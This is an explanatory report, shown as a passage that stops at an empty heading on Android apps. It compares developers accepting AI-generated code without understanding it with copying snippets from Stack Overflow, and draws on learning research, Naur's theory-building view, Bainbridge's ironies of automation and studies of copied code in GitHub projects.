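# Accepting AI-generated code without understanding it, compared with copying from Stack Overflow

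## Background: copied snippets, generated code and what it means to understand a program

Software developers have long built programs partly from other people's code. From about 2008 the best-known source was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. AI systems that write code have since taken over much of that role. With either source, a developer can finish a task without understanding the code. Critics of the AI systems argue that some of the productivity gain is only apparent, because developers never develop the skill or slowly lose it. Others often reply that people said the same about copying from Stack Overflow. That reply works only if the two habits are alike in the ways that affect understanding.

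### Stack Overflow and the complaint about copying

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, two programmers with widely read blogs, opened Stack Overflow to the public in September 2008 as a free alternative to sites that kept answers behind a paywall. A user posts a specific programming problem. Other users post answers, usually a few lines of code with some explanation, and readers vote these up or down. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, and comments often point out a bug or a case that the answer misses. In 2019, Spolsky wrote in *The next CEO of Stack Overflow*, a post on his blog Joel on Software, that practically every developer in the world used the site.

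People mostly took snippets from Stack Overflow, short pieces of code that they placed in their own programs. Taking snippets became a standing joke, and the company eventually joined in. Stack Overflow's *Introducing The Key* (2021), an April Fools' Day announcement, advertised a keyboard made for copying and pasting, and the website began warning visitors who copied anything that they had nearly used up their free copies. After readers asked to buy the keyboard, the company put it on sale, and the first production run sold out in six hours. The prank also produced a log of visitors' copying, which showed that one visitor in four copied something within five minutes of opening a question. Stack Overflow (2021) told its users to forgive themselves for copying, which it called "knowledge reuse" and said helps people learn and get working code sooner.

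People complained about programmers copying code they didn't understand long before Stack Overflow existed. "Copy-and-paste programming" is an old insult for writing programs by assembling repeated or borrowed pieces, and it implies that the programmer could not have written a proper general solution. The label is a little unfair, since experienced programmers also keep collections of tested snippets and paste from them knowingly. "Cargo cult programming" refers more specifically to using code without understanding it. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that has included the term since 1991, applies it to programmers who include code as a ritual. The code supposedly works around some past bug, but usually nobody ever fully understood the bug or why the code seemed to fix it. The name comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's story of Pacific islanders who built imitation runways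 in the hope that wartime supply planes would return (anthropologists now tend to avoid the expression "cargo cult").

OdeToCode's *Cargo Cults* (2006) quotes a sharper definition from the programmer Eric Lippert. He describes cargo cult programmers as knowing what the code does but not how it does it, so they cannot make meaningful changes to it. Instead, they make random changes and test until something works. By this definition, their lack of understanding stays hidden while the code runs as intended and becomes a problem when somebody has to change it.

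By 2015, developers who work almost entirely by pasting from Stack Overflow had a nickname, "full Stack Overflow developers", a pun on "full-stack developers", who work on every layer of a web application. Christian Heilmann, then at Microsoft, wrote in SitePoint's *The Full Stack Overflow Developer* that they paste code "instead of understanding what they are doing". Heilmann conceded that pasting often works, that employers want results quickly, and that nobody can know everything in a modern product. But Heilmann argued that the shortest answer tends to win the votes even when it is unreadable, that flawed examples survive for years because people keep copying them, and that debugging suffers. Heilmann thought the practice did the most damage to the developers themselves, who miss the repetition and failure that make skills stick. Heilmann supported this last point with an analogy to learning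 to drive, and the essay contains no measurements, but it includes much of the present argument about AI.

### From autocomplete to coding agents

AI coding tools differ mainly in how much of the work around the code they leave to the user. Autocomplete came first. GitHub Copilot, which GitHub and OpenAI announced in June 2021, suggests code in the editor as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. A chat assistant answers in a conversation and leaves the user to copy code into the program. A coding agent edits the user's files itself and can run and test the result. Agents spread quickly from the first half of 2025. A developer can now describe a change in a sentence or two and get back a finished pull request, which is a proposed change that reviewers look at before it is added to a project.

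Someone copying from Stack Overflow had to find a question close to their own, choose an answer, and adapt the code. Each step gave them a chance to read the code, though they didn't have to. A chat assistant leaves little of this work because it writes for the user's own problem, often with the user's own variable names, and with an agent the user doesn't even paste the code. The blog nmn.gl favours Stack Overflow because of this difference, arguing that readers had to work through discussions among several experts and came away knowing why a solution worked. *Hacks and Techniques for Learning*, a beginners' guide on beej.us, applies the same rule to both sources. It says learners should not paste code unless they have already struggled with the problem and completely understand the code. Both views are opinions from experience, and whether Stack Overflow's users actually read the discussions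 is an empirical question.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for the extreme case in February 2025. The vibe coder says what the program should do, accepts the code without a thorough review, runs it, and asks for changes if the result looks wrong. The broader and more neutral term "delegation" means asking an AI system for finished code and using it without working through it. Delegation can be sensible, but it becomes overreliance when developers accept code they should have checked or written themselves.

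How much code AI now writes depends on what one counts. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, the largest website for hosting code, began with an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. This is a share of proposed changes, not lines of code, and it includes only agents that GitHub could detect. The toolmaker JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026) reports that these developers estimated, on average, that agents wrote about 47% of their code entirely. The figure is rough because respondents chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to more than 100%.

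Neither number measures understanding, since a developer can read every line of an agent's draft before accepting it, or none. In the survey, about a quarter of senior developers had agents write over 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors. The heaviest delegators include many people who learned to program without delegating, although worries about delegation usually centre on beginners. By June 2026 the number of new Stack Overflow questions per month had fallen more than 99% from its 2014 peak, so the comparison is increasingly with a past habit.

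### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who disagree about AI-generated code are often answering different questions. One is whether developers who delegate coding to AI understand less, either about the program they are working on or about programming in general. Another is whether those developers realize they understand less. A third is whether this matters to them or to the people who depend on their software.

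Someone who has an agent write a script for renaming holiday photographs may understand none of it, know that, and be right not to care. Someone else may accept a payment routine, feel sure of how it works, and discover they were wrong when it fails. The second person has an illusion of competence, which is a belief that one understands more, or can do more alone, than a test shows. A study that establishes a loss of understanding has therefore not established an illusion of competence, and neither finding settles whether anyone is worse off.

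### Testing whether somebody understands a program

Code comprehension means being able to say what code does and why, predict the effect of a change, and find faults in it. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, describe it as building a mental model of how the program works. Beginners tend to build this model line by line, while experienced developers more often start from the overall structure and recognise familiar patterns as they work down to the details. Qiao and colleagues cite estimates that comprehension accounts for 52% to 70% of the time spent maintaining and extending software.

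Comprehension also comes in degrees, and how much a developer needs depends on the task. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) therefore judge it relative to the task in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. One of the programs they asked participants to write was a grade calculator, and a simplified version shows how the common tests of comprehension differ. Suppose a function takes an exam percentage and returns "pass" for 50 or more and "fail" for anything less.

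- **Recall.** The researcher takes the code away and asks about it, for instance whether it did anything about percentages above 100.
- **Tracing.** The participant sees the code and works out by hand what it returns for a given input, say exactly 50.
- **Finding faults.** The researcher quietly changes "50 or more" to "more than 50" and waits to see whether the participant notices. Small planted errors of this kind are called mutations.
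- **Extending.** The participant has to add something, such as a distinction for 70 and above, without breaking the rest.

None of these measures isolates understanding. Recall favours whoever typed the code, and a competent developer may forget a detail that is quick to look up. A skilled reader can trace an unfamiliar program, so a good score may have little to do with having produced the code. Extending code is closest to real work, but it also tests the ability to write new code, and the result also depends on whether participants may use AI during the test. Oertel and colleagues chose fault-finding because it is easy to mark and they could set the same task for code that participants had written, generated or never seen. They also didn't mention the test while participants were programming, since people who expect a test study harder than they would at work. For the same reason, findings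 from an announced test may not apply to ordinary work.

Researchers sometimes ask participants how well they understand the code. Qiao and colleagues list such confidence ratings among the usual ways of evaluating comprehension, but to detect an illusion of competence, researchers must compare the ratings with test scores.

### Performance, learning and loss

Performance is how well someone does a task at the time, with whatever help they have. Learning is what they can do afterwards that they could not do before. A student who hands in a working program that an assistant wrote has performed well but may have learned nothing, while one who spends the hour failing may have learned quite a lot. Workplace output figures nearly always measure performance, so they provide little evidence about learning.

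Skill formation, which means gaining a new skill, is also different from skill loss, which is the decline of a skill someone already had. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A researcher can study formation by letting people work with a programming tool they do not know and testing them the same day. To study loss, a researcher has to measure experienced people's unaided ability, wait months or years while they delegate work, and measure it again. An hour-long experiment therefore cannot show that participants' skills have declined, even if they perform badly.

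In this report, cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a program and how well they need to understand it for their next task. Even an excellent programmer has cognitive debt towards a program they have never read but must now repair. Some writers prefer "comprehension debt" or "epistemic debt", and others use "cognitive debt" to mean a decline in a person's thinking or a team's fading shared understanding of its own software. The metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing, because it saves time now but takes extra time later. Oertel and colleagues point out that developers using AI can incur cognitive debt for code they produced themselves a few minutes ago, which may be new. The size of the debt depends on what humans will still have to do, which is disputed.

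### How the experiments make their comparisons

Most experiments on these questions use one of two designs. In a between-subjects experiment, the researcher randomly assigns each participant to one condition, such as working with or without an AI assistant, and then compares the groups. Participants' experience of one condition can't affect their performance in the other, because each works under only one. The results are noisy, though, because programmers differ enormously in ability and a small study may by chance put the better ones in one group.

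In a crossover experiment, every participant works under every condition, and the researcher varies the order. Oertel and colleagues had each person program one task alone, program another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. They rotated tasks and orders through 36 possible arrangements so that an easy task or a tired participant would not systematically favour one condition. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out and the experiment needs fewer participants. The design suits questions about particular pieces of code but is poorly suited to studying skill formation, because a participant who has learned a tool in the first half cannot unlearn it for the second.

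To compare results from tests with different scales, researchers often report Cohen's d:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If one group averages 70 points, the other averages 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 10/20, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group, so the two groups still overlap a lot. With 25 people in each group, a measured d of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 1. Values from crossover experiments need care because some researchers divide by the spread of the differences between each person's own scores. That spread is often narrower than the spread between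 people, which makes the same gap look larger.

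## What learning theory predicts, and the objection that the skill is no longer needed

Long before AI systems wrote code, psychologists had reasons to expect that people learn less when they are given finished answers. Their evidence comes from word lists, picture puzzles and physics textbooks, so applying it to software requires some extrapolation. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, reached a related conclusion by looking at programming teams. If these accounts are right, developers who delegate coding will understand less. But someone can accept this prediction and still think that most people can now do without the skill of writing code by hand.

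### Remembering what one has produced

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested whether people remember a word better if they come up with it themselves. They gave 24 psychology students 100 index cards. Half the students read pairs of related words, such as "rapid–fast". The other half saw "rapid–f" and a rule, in this case that the answer was a synonym, and had to supply "fast". Both groups said the same pairs aloud. On a recognition test straight afterwards, the students who had supplied the words did clearly better. This advantage, which psychologists call the generation effect, appeared in four more experiments, whether or not the students knew that a test was coming.

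The students' task was easy, though. They typically got only about 6% of the words wrong, and Slamecka and Graf left those out of the scoring. Programmers fail far more often, and the experiments do not show whether an hour of failed attempts improves memory. Another result may be relevant to AI. In an experiment with rhyming pairs, students remembered the word they had produced better than if they had read it, but they recognised the cue no better. A developer who delegates to AI writes the prompt and at most reads the code, so by analogy they should remember the request better than the solution. This is a long extrapolation from a finding about single words.

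A second line of research concerns cognitive offloading, which Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Setting a phone reminder is one example. Offloading usually helps at the time, but it may have drawbacks later.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured how offloading impairs memory in three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied 20 layouts of 12 pictures on a tablet. They couldn't see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to either memorise several pictures at once or look back more often. In the first experiment, half of them had to wait two seconds before each look at the original. The delay made them look less often and memorise more. They copied less well than the others, even with the waiting time subtracted,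 but did better on a surprise test in which they had to rebuild the layouts from memory.

Offloading harmed memory even in the second experiment, where the researchers told participants in advance about the memory test. The harm almost disappeared only in the third experiment, among participants who knew about the test and had to offload as much as possible. Perhaps these people, with no choice about how to copy, put the effort they saved into learning the pictures. A developer who expects to maintain some generated code is more like the participants in the second experiment, who knew about the test and could decide how much to offload. According to *Get the unbalance right*, a later paper on offloading, people tend to offload more than they need to, and they do so more if they were previously allowed to.

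### Explaining and struggling

A Stack Overflow answer often resembles a worked example in a textbook. Both give steps that reach the right result, sometimes with little explanation of why each step is there. In *Self-Explanations*, a report from the 1980s, Chi, Bassok and colleagues studied how eight students used such examples while learning Newtonian mechanics. The students read a textbook chapter, thought aloud while studying three examples, and then solved 19 problems. The researchers compared the four best solvers, who averaged 82%, with the other four, who averaged 46%.

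Before they saw the examples, both groups could state Newton's laws equally well. While studying, the good solvers produced about 16 explanations of the physics per example and the poor solvers about four. The good solvers also noticed 9.3 times per example that they didn't understand something, compared with 1.1 times for the poor solvers. One example included an unexplained instruction to treat the knot joining three strings as "the body", and the whole solution depended on it. Three of the four good solvers were puzzled by it, and none of the poor solvers were. When the poor solvers then tried their first problems, they went back to the first line of the example and read on until they found an equation they could copy.

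Eight students are too few to establish much, and good students may simply explain more. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, therefore asked 14 schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among those who explained and by 22 among those who reread. The gap was relatively larger on difficult questions. However, the children who explained spent about twice as long on the text, which may account for some of their advantage. Chi and colleagues also cite a study of students learning the programming language LISP, which found the same correlation between explaining and solving problems.

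If this applies to working developers, whether they explain code to themselves matters more than where they got it. AI might help, since a chat assistant can explain any line on request and a Stack Overflow page can't, but receiving an explanation is different from producing one. Chi and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies of group work in mathematics and computer science. Students who gave detailed explanations tended to achieve more, while receiving them had few significant links with achievement.

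The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for changes that make practice harder but improve learning. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) lists four: varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics, spacing out sessions, and testing oneself instead of rereading. Matuschak's *Desirable difficulties, after Bjork* cites less frequent feedback as another example, taken from the 1994 paper. These difficulties lower performance during training, so a learner who judges a method by today's results will tend to avoid them.

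A difficulty helps people learn only if they know enough to overcome it. A beginner who does not know the right search term may learn nothing from an afternoon of failed searches. So critics of AI who defend Stack Overflow have to show that the extra time it took went into something that builds understanding.

### The program as its authors' theory

The psychological findings concern individual learners. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is about what happens to programs when people have to change them. Naur thought that the main product of programming was a "theory", meaning the programmers' knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program's text was secondary. In this sense, which comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer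 who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the real world and why it is written that way, and can see how best to fit in a change.

Naur's best example is of two teams working on a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The first team had written a good compiler, and the second wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second team had the full code, extensive design notes and the first team's advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored features the compiler already had, even though the notes discussed them at length. The first team saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing design. Other programmers later took over without this advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made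 it useless.

Another case was a factory monitoring system with about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it full time for years and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Groups at individual sites had documentation and guidance but regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced programmers solved easily.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. Naur also thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone. This seems too strong, since programmers do take over abandoned software. It is easier to accept Naur's more cautious claim that reviving a program is expensive and may leave the new team with a theory that does not quite fit the code. The evidence for either claim is a handful of cases involving large systems,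 drawn from Naur's own experience and that of acquaintances.

On this view, copying a snippet loses little. Five lines for sorting a list contain hardly any theory, and the developer still has to know why the program needs a sorted list. When an agent designs and writes a whole feature, nobody may have that knowledge. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, points out that this goes beyond Naur's worry about teams that had a theory and then dispersed, because perhaps nobody ever had a theory of a generated change. Naur advised new teams to throw a dead program away and solve the problem afresh. AI makes that easy, but Ginac argues that regenerating the code skips the thinking that made a fresh start worthwhile.

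Ginac also describes how people who do have a theory can end up with an outdated one. In an invented example, an engineer knows a payment service well because she designed its protection against duplicate charges. Over six months she approves a series of generated changes that all pass their tests. When customers start seeing duplicate charges, she looks at the check she wrote and finds it working as she intended. One of the changes had altered the identifier that the check relies on, so each repeated attempt now looks like a new payment. Her skill has not declined, but her understanding of the program is out of date. Ginac suggests distinguishing this from carelessness by telling the engineer to verify the code. A careless engineer would then find the fault, while one with an outdated theory would still miss it. Nobody has run the test, and Ginac presents the account as a framework for research.

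### One task done three ways

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in a table, and a developer has to add a shipping charge to each row. Shipping costs 5 euros for parcels up to 2 kg and 9 euros for heavier ones. The program uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The developer does not know pandas well and thinks of the task as a loop that visits one row at a time.

On Stack Overflow, the developer might find an answer that uses `iterrows`, a pandas function for looping over rows, and adapt it like this:

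```python
for index, row in orders.iterrows():
    row["shipping"] = 5 if row["weight"] <= 2 else 9
```

This runs without an error, but the table stays as it was. The loop writes each charge into a separate object that holds the row's values, and the charge never gets back to the table. Another answer on the page, or a comment, may warn about this and recommend calculating the whole column at once, which is also much faster for large tables:

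```python
orders["shipping"] = np.where(orders["weight"] <= 2, 5, 9)
```

`np` is NumPy, a numerical library. A chat assistant would probably give the second version straight away, with the right column names. A coding agent would find the file, add the line, run the program and report that the charges are there.

| Step | Copying from Stack Overflow | Asking a chat assistant | Telling a coding agent |
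|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing the problem | Turn it into a general question about looping over rows | Describe the table and the rule | State the result wanted |
| Searching | Find a question close to one's own | None | None; the agent looks through the files |
| Choosing between answers | Compare the loop with the whole-column version | None, unless the developer asks for alternatives | None, unless the developer asks for alternatives |
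| Reading objections | Comments and rival answers are on the page | None, unless the developer asks | None, unless the developer asks |
| Adapting | Change the names and write in the shipping rule | Little or none | None |
| Integrating | Paste the code in the right place | Paste the code in the right place | None |
| Debugging | Work out why the column is missing | Work it out, or describe the fault to the assistant | Check the result; the agent repairs most faults |

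The theories predict that some of these steps teach more than others. Writing the shipping rule by hand is a small act of generation. Comparing the loop with the whole-column version and finding out why the column is missing both encourage self-explanation. A developer who does both will probably remember that changing `row` does not change the table. Few people would want to go back to scrolling through search results and renaming columns, which teach very little.

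Both versions of the code also charge 9 euros for an order with no recorded weight, because the comparison with 2 comes out false. If the shop also sells e-books and leaves their weight blank, customers will pay 9 euros to have a file shipped to them. Nothing in the table above guarantees that anybody will notice, because that depends on knowing what the shop sells, the kind of knowledge Naur had in mind. A developer who writes the rule by hand may be a little more likely to think of it. But a good agent may inspect the data, find the blank weights and ask the developer what to do about them. The developer would then learn something that copying might never have taught them.

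Many of the differences in the table are differences of degree. Stack Overflow users could always take the top answer and ignore the comments, and a curious developer can ask an assistant for alternatives and objections. The differences become ones of kind where Stack Overflow users couldn't skip a step. Its answers dealt with other people's data, so developers had to work out how those problems matched their own. A web page also couldn't run the program, so the developer had to deal with a fault such as the missing shipping column, whereas an agent may fix it before the developer learns of it.

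The size of the job matters most. Nobody could copy an entire online shop from Stack Overflow, so developers had to divide their problem into pieces small enough to ask about and then fit them together. An agent can now do both, while a chat assistant does part of this work.

### The dispute between Goel and Tietze

In 2025, Namanyay Goel wrote an essay on new junior developers, with a graph that showed AI as fast but low in knowledge and Stack Overflow as slow but high in knowledge. Christian Tietze replied the same year, in *Comparing Use of AI vs Learning to Code Has Nothing to Do With Knowledge*, that the graph was wrong. Tietze pointed out that people used to associate Stack Overflow with copying code without understanding it, while "real programmers" supposedly read manuals and books.

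Tietze took a harder line than Goel, although this sounds like a defence of AI. Tietze argued that an AI system that simply generates code does not belong on a graph of knowledge at all, because people get only speed from it. Tietze called the two processes "incommensurable" and compared them to apples and bricks, drawing on projects in which people had done little except test the app and report faults to the model. The resulting code was easy enough to read line by line, but Tietze could find no train of thought in it, and it mishandled memory in ways that caused subtle faults.

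Tietze then acknowledged that people can also have a model write a tutorial for their own problem and think about how to use what they learn. This concession matters more than the graph because it makes the knowledge gained depend on how someone uses the source, as it always did with Stack Overflow. Goel's account fits readers who follow the discussion, while Tietze's reminder applies to those who paste the top answer. Tietze's description of generated code dates from early 2025, and later models write much better code. Tietze's point about knowledge still holds, because a developer who never reads the code learns nothing from the improvement.

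### Is generated code just another layer?

Programmers have given up skills before. Early programmers had to write machine code, but now only a few specialists can read the machine code that compilers produce, and everyone else works without that skill. Some people see generated code as the next step. They expect developers to write their instructions in English and leave reading Python to specialists.

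The usual reply is that a compiler follows a specification, which fixes what each statement in the programming language means. A compiler that does something else has a bug, and fixing it helps every user of that compiler. English has no such specification. The request "Add a shipping charge based on weight" leaves open what happens to e-books, so the model has to choose. That choice appears only in the Python code, so a developer can usually work out what the program will do by reading the code, but not by reading only the request.

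A model may also answer the same request differently each time, but this matters less, because even an answer that never varied would include a decision about the e-books. The contrast with compilers isn't absolute. The C standard leaves the behaviour of some faulty programs undefined, and compilers can handle them in surprising ways.

Developers can also narrow the gap by writing more detailed requests and tests. Someone who has specified how to handle missing weights, refunds and foreign addresses has done a good part of what Naur called building a theory, even if they never look at the code. The comparison with compilers is therefore fairly good for a developer who specifies carefully, but poor for a vibe coder. The comparison also depends on whether the team keeps its prompts. Developers who use a compiler keep and edit the source code, and can recompile it at any time. If a team keeps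 the generated code but discards the prompts, the next change has to start from code that perhaps nobody has read.

### When the supervisor has to take over

Even if an automatic system works well, someone may have to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied this problem in factories and power plants, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, usually watching the system and stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes skill, which fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators tend to take over when the process is behaving strangely, so they need to be better than average then.

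Bainbridge thought that operators' knowledge of a process develops only when they use it and see the results, and that classroom teaching was a weak substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the time were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. This was an early version of today's worry about junior developers, and it involves both experienced operators losing their skills and their successors failing to develop them.

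People supervising an automated system can't keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Something similar can happen when a developer approves a long series of generated changes. Also, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions. Bainbridge's paper is an argument that draws on earlier studies, and it predates AI coding by decades. But Oertel and colleagues relate the same ironies to people who move from producing work to evaluating what AI produces, and the essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies them to office workers who monitor agents.

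The problem is less severe in software than in a power plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and there is no time for that in an emergency. A developer can often restore the previous version of a program and study the faulty one at leisure. Bainbridge herself advised shutting a process down automatically if this was simple and cheap. Restoring the previous version helps less when the fault has already damaged data, or when that version contains it too.

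In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) gives a personal account of fading coding skills. Malouf has programmed for more than ten years and works at a large technology company, where agents now do much of the work. On a simple coding test, Malouf could have explained the solution to somebody else but could not write it, and gave up. This is one person's recollection, with no earlier score for comparison. More usefully, Malouf asks whether AI will get better at writing and debugging code fast enough to make up for what engineers lose.

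So far, coding agents have done better than many critics expected. By late 2026 the strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can test and repair their own code. This undermines the part of Bainbridge's argument that assumes humans must make the repairs. If an agent can diagnose a fault in a program that nobody has read, a developer who has forgotten how to diagnose faults loses little. Similarly, most programmers who run into a compiler bug report it and wait for somebody else to fix it.

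Bainbridge also argued that the automated systems that rarely need help may require the most operator training. As agents improve, people will step in less often, so they will have had less recent practice when they face the faults that the agents could not fix. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common such faults are and how much harm they do. A shop that overcharges for e-books can refund its customers, but it makes more sense to pay for people who can still read the code where mistakes are harder to reverse.

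A second agent can check the first one's work, but someone still has to decide that e-books should ship free. That person has to know the shop but hardly needs to know pandas. Developers can probably forget the names of library functions first without harm, then perhaps how to write a loop. Knowing what the program is supposed to do will remain necessary for much longer, and a test of library functions is a poor measure of that knowledge.

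## Logs, repositories and security studies of copying from Stack Overflow

Researchers studied copying from Stack Overflow for years before AI took over much of the site's role. Most studied the traces that copying leaves, such as clipboard events, matching lines in other programs, and security holes. They could count these traces in large numbers, but they rarely met the people who had copied the code and hardly ever checked what those people had understood.

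### Two weeks of clipboard data

Stack Overflow logged copying on its site from 26 March to 9 April 2021, during its April Fools' prank. A quarter of visitors copied something soon after arriving, and the log recorded 40,623,987 copies from 7,305,042 posts and comments. People copied from answers about ten times as often as from questions and about 35 times as often as from comments. They copied code more than ten times as often as the text around it. The most copied piece of code, with 11,829 copies, came from an answer about looping over the rows of a pandas table.

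About 52% of copies from answers came from answers not marked as accepted, although some questions had no accepted answer. Visitors copied one answer 288 times even though its score was below zero. It was a more concise version of the accepted answer above it, so these visitors may have been impatient, or they may have read both and preferred the shorter one.

The log is not enough to settle this, because a copy event shows only that somebody copied some text. The company did not record the text. A visitor might have copied an error message to search for it, or a line of code to see what it did. Even when someone pasted a whole snippet into a program, they may have read it closely before or after doing so, or not at all.

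The log also leaves out everyone who read an answer and then wrote their own version. Kyle Pollard, the developer who built the prank's pop-up window, said that copying was a necessity early in a career but that developers later tend to understand an answer and rewrite the code themselves. The log offers only weak support for this, because although users with a higher reputation on the site copied slightly less, the company's analyst did not trust the pattern, and 86% of the copies came from people who had no account or were not logged in. The prank also fell within the two weeks, so some of the copying may have come from visitors trying to get around its fake limit.

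### Copied code in GitHub projects

In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) searched Java code on GitHub for snippets copied from Stack Overflow. The site's licence lets anyone reuse the code if they credit the source. They used three search methods because a search for exact copies misses edited ones, and a looser search is too slow to run on all the code.

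Baltes and Diehl wrote search patterns by hand for the ten Java answers that programmers credited most often, and found copies in 4,198 files. They estimated that programmers had credited at most 23% of these copies. They then ran a clone detector, a program that finds duplicated code, on 222 snippets and 2,313 popular projects. About 9% of the projects contained a copy, and 24% of the files with copies included a credit. They also searched 64,281 projects for exact copies of 29,370 snippets and found 1,369 copies, of which programmers had credited 7.6%. They concluded that programmers credit at most a quarter of the code they copy.

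A missing credit is weak evidence that a developer didn't understand the code, since an expert may paste a familiar snippet without a link. A beginner may also add a link without reading anything. Among 87 GitHub users Baltes and Diehl surveyed, 67% did not know they had to give credit, so many were probably just unaware of the licence. Baltes and Diehl also assumed, without testing it, that developers copied code without thoroughly understanding it.

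The snippet credited most often in Baltes and Diehl's study is a short method that turns a number of bytes into readable text, such as "1.0 kB" for 1,000 bytes. It works for most inputs, but the version they print turns 999,999 bytes into "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB" because it chooses the unit before it rounds the number. A developer could find this error by tracing the code by hand for that input. Baltes and Diehl found the snippet in 448 different files, but one cannot tell from a file whether the person who pasted it had traced the code.

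The evidence on whether people adapted what they copied is slightly better. Baltes and Diehl examined 100 places where a programmer had credited a Stack Overflow answer. The programmer had changed the code in 60 of them and copied it as it was in 22. However, renaming a variable counted as a change, and programmers who give credit may be more careful than the majority who do not.

Baltes and Diehl also showed each project owner one matching piece of code and asked whether it had come from Stack Overflow. Of the 74 who answered, 43 said yes, 20 said no and 11 did not know. Baltes and Diehl checked the code of the 20 who said no and thought that 12 of the matches still looked like copies, though some of that code was also available elsewhere. A few of these owners may have forgotten that they had not written the code themselves.

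Without a link to the original page, whoever maintains the program later may not learn that somebody has corrected the answer. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in open-source software. According to Koltermann's summary of their results in *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security* (2024), security fixes to a snippet often fail to reach the programs that contain it. This can happen even if the person who copied the snippet understood it at the time.

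### What users said about snippets

Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Oliveto (2017), in *Awareness and Experience of Developers to Outdated and License-Violating Code*, surveyed 201 people who regularly answered questions on Stack Overflow and 89 who visited it for help. The visitors were a convenience sample, and at least 39% of them came from Thailand. Of the 89 visitors, 64% reused code from the site at least once a week, and most did not know the licence.

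Two thirds of the visitors had run into problems with code they reused. Of these 57 people, 40 had used code that answered the question on the page but did not quite fit their own problem, 39 had encountered outdated code, and 28 had tried solutions that did not work. Thirty-six of the 57 had never reported a problem to the site, so the next visitor may have copied the same code without a warning.

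One person who wrote answers was slightly worried that others "blindly copy my code without even understanding what the code does". Another complained at greater length about professionals who did the same. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (2018), a companion paper to the survey, takes such comments as a sign that people copy code without understanding it. However, people who post answers see only the votes and comments they receive, not what visitors do with the code. Their remarks show that the habit had a bad reputation among experts, as the jokes about it already suggested.

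In *Understanding Stack Overflow Code Fragments*, Treude and Robillard (2017) studied understanding more directly. They asked 321 developers whether snippets from the site were self-explanatory, and the developers thought fewer than half were. Some snippets were incomplete, cluttered or badly named, and others lacked an explanation of why the code was written as it was. This last complaint is consistent with Naur's view that a program's text cannot convey the reasons behind it.

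The rest of the page could make up for some of this. In the survey by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, more than 80% of visitors agreed that the surrounding question and answers helped them understand a snippet, and only two disagreed. But people may overestimate how much they gain from an explanation, and nobody tested whether these visitors understood the code.

In *How Do Developers Utilize Source Code from Stack Overflow?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2018) surveyed 453 open-source developers about what kept them from reusing code from the site. The three main barriers were low-quality code, code that was hard to understand, and the work needed to make a snippet fit. The second barrier suggests that these developers were reluctant to paste code they could not follow.

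Wu and colleagues also examined 289 files that mentioned a Stack Overflow page. In 35.5% of them, the developer had kept the link to consult later. Some developers had written their own version from the description in an answer, even though the answer included finished code. The reasoning behind the generation effect implies that they learned more than they would have by pasting the code. As in the study of GitHub projects, though, the sample included only developers who left a link, and they may not be typical.

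### Insecure snippets in Android apps

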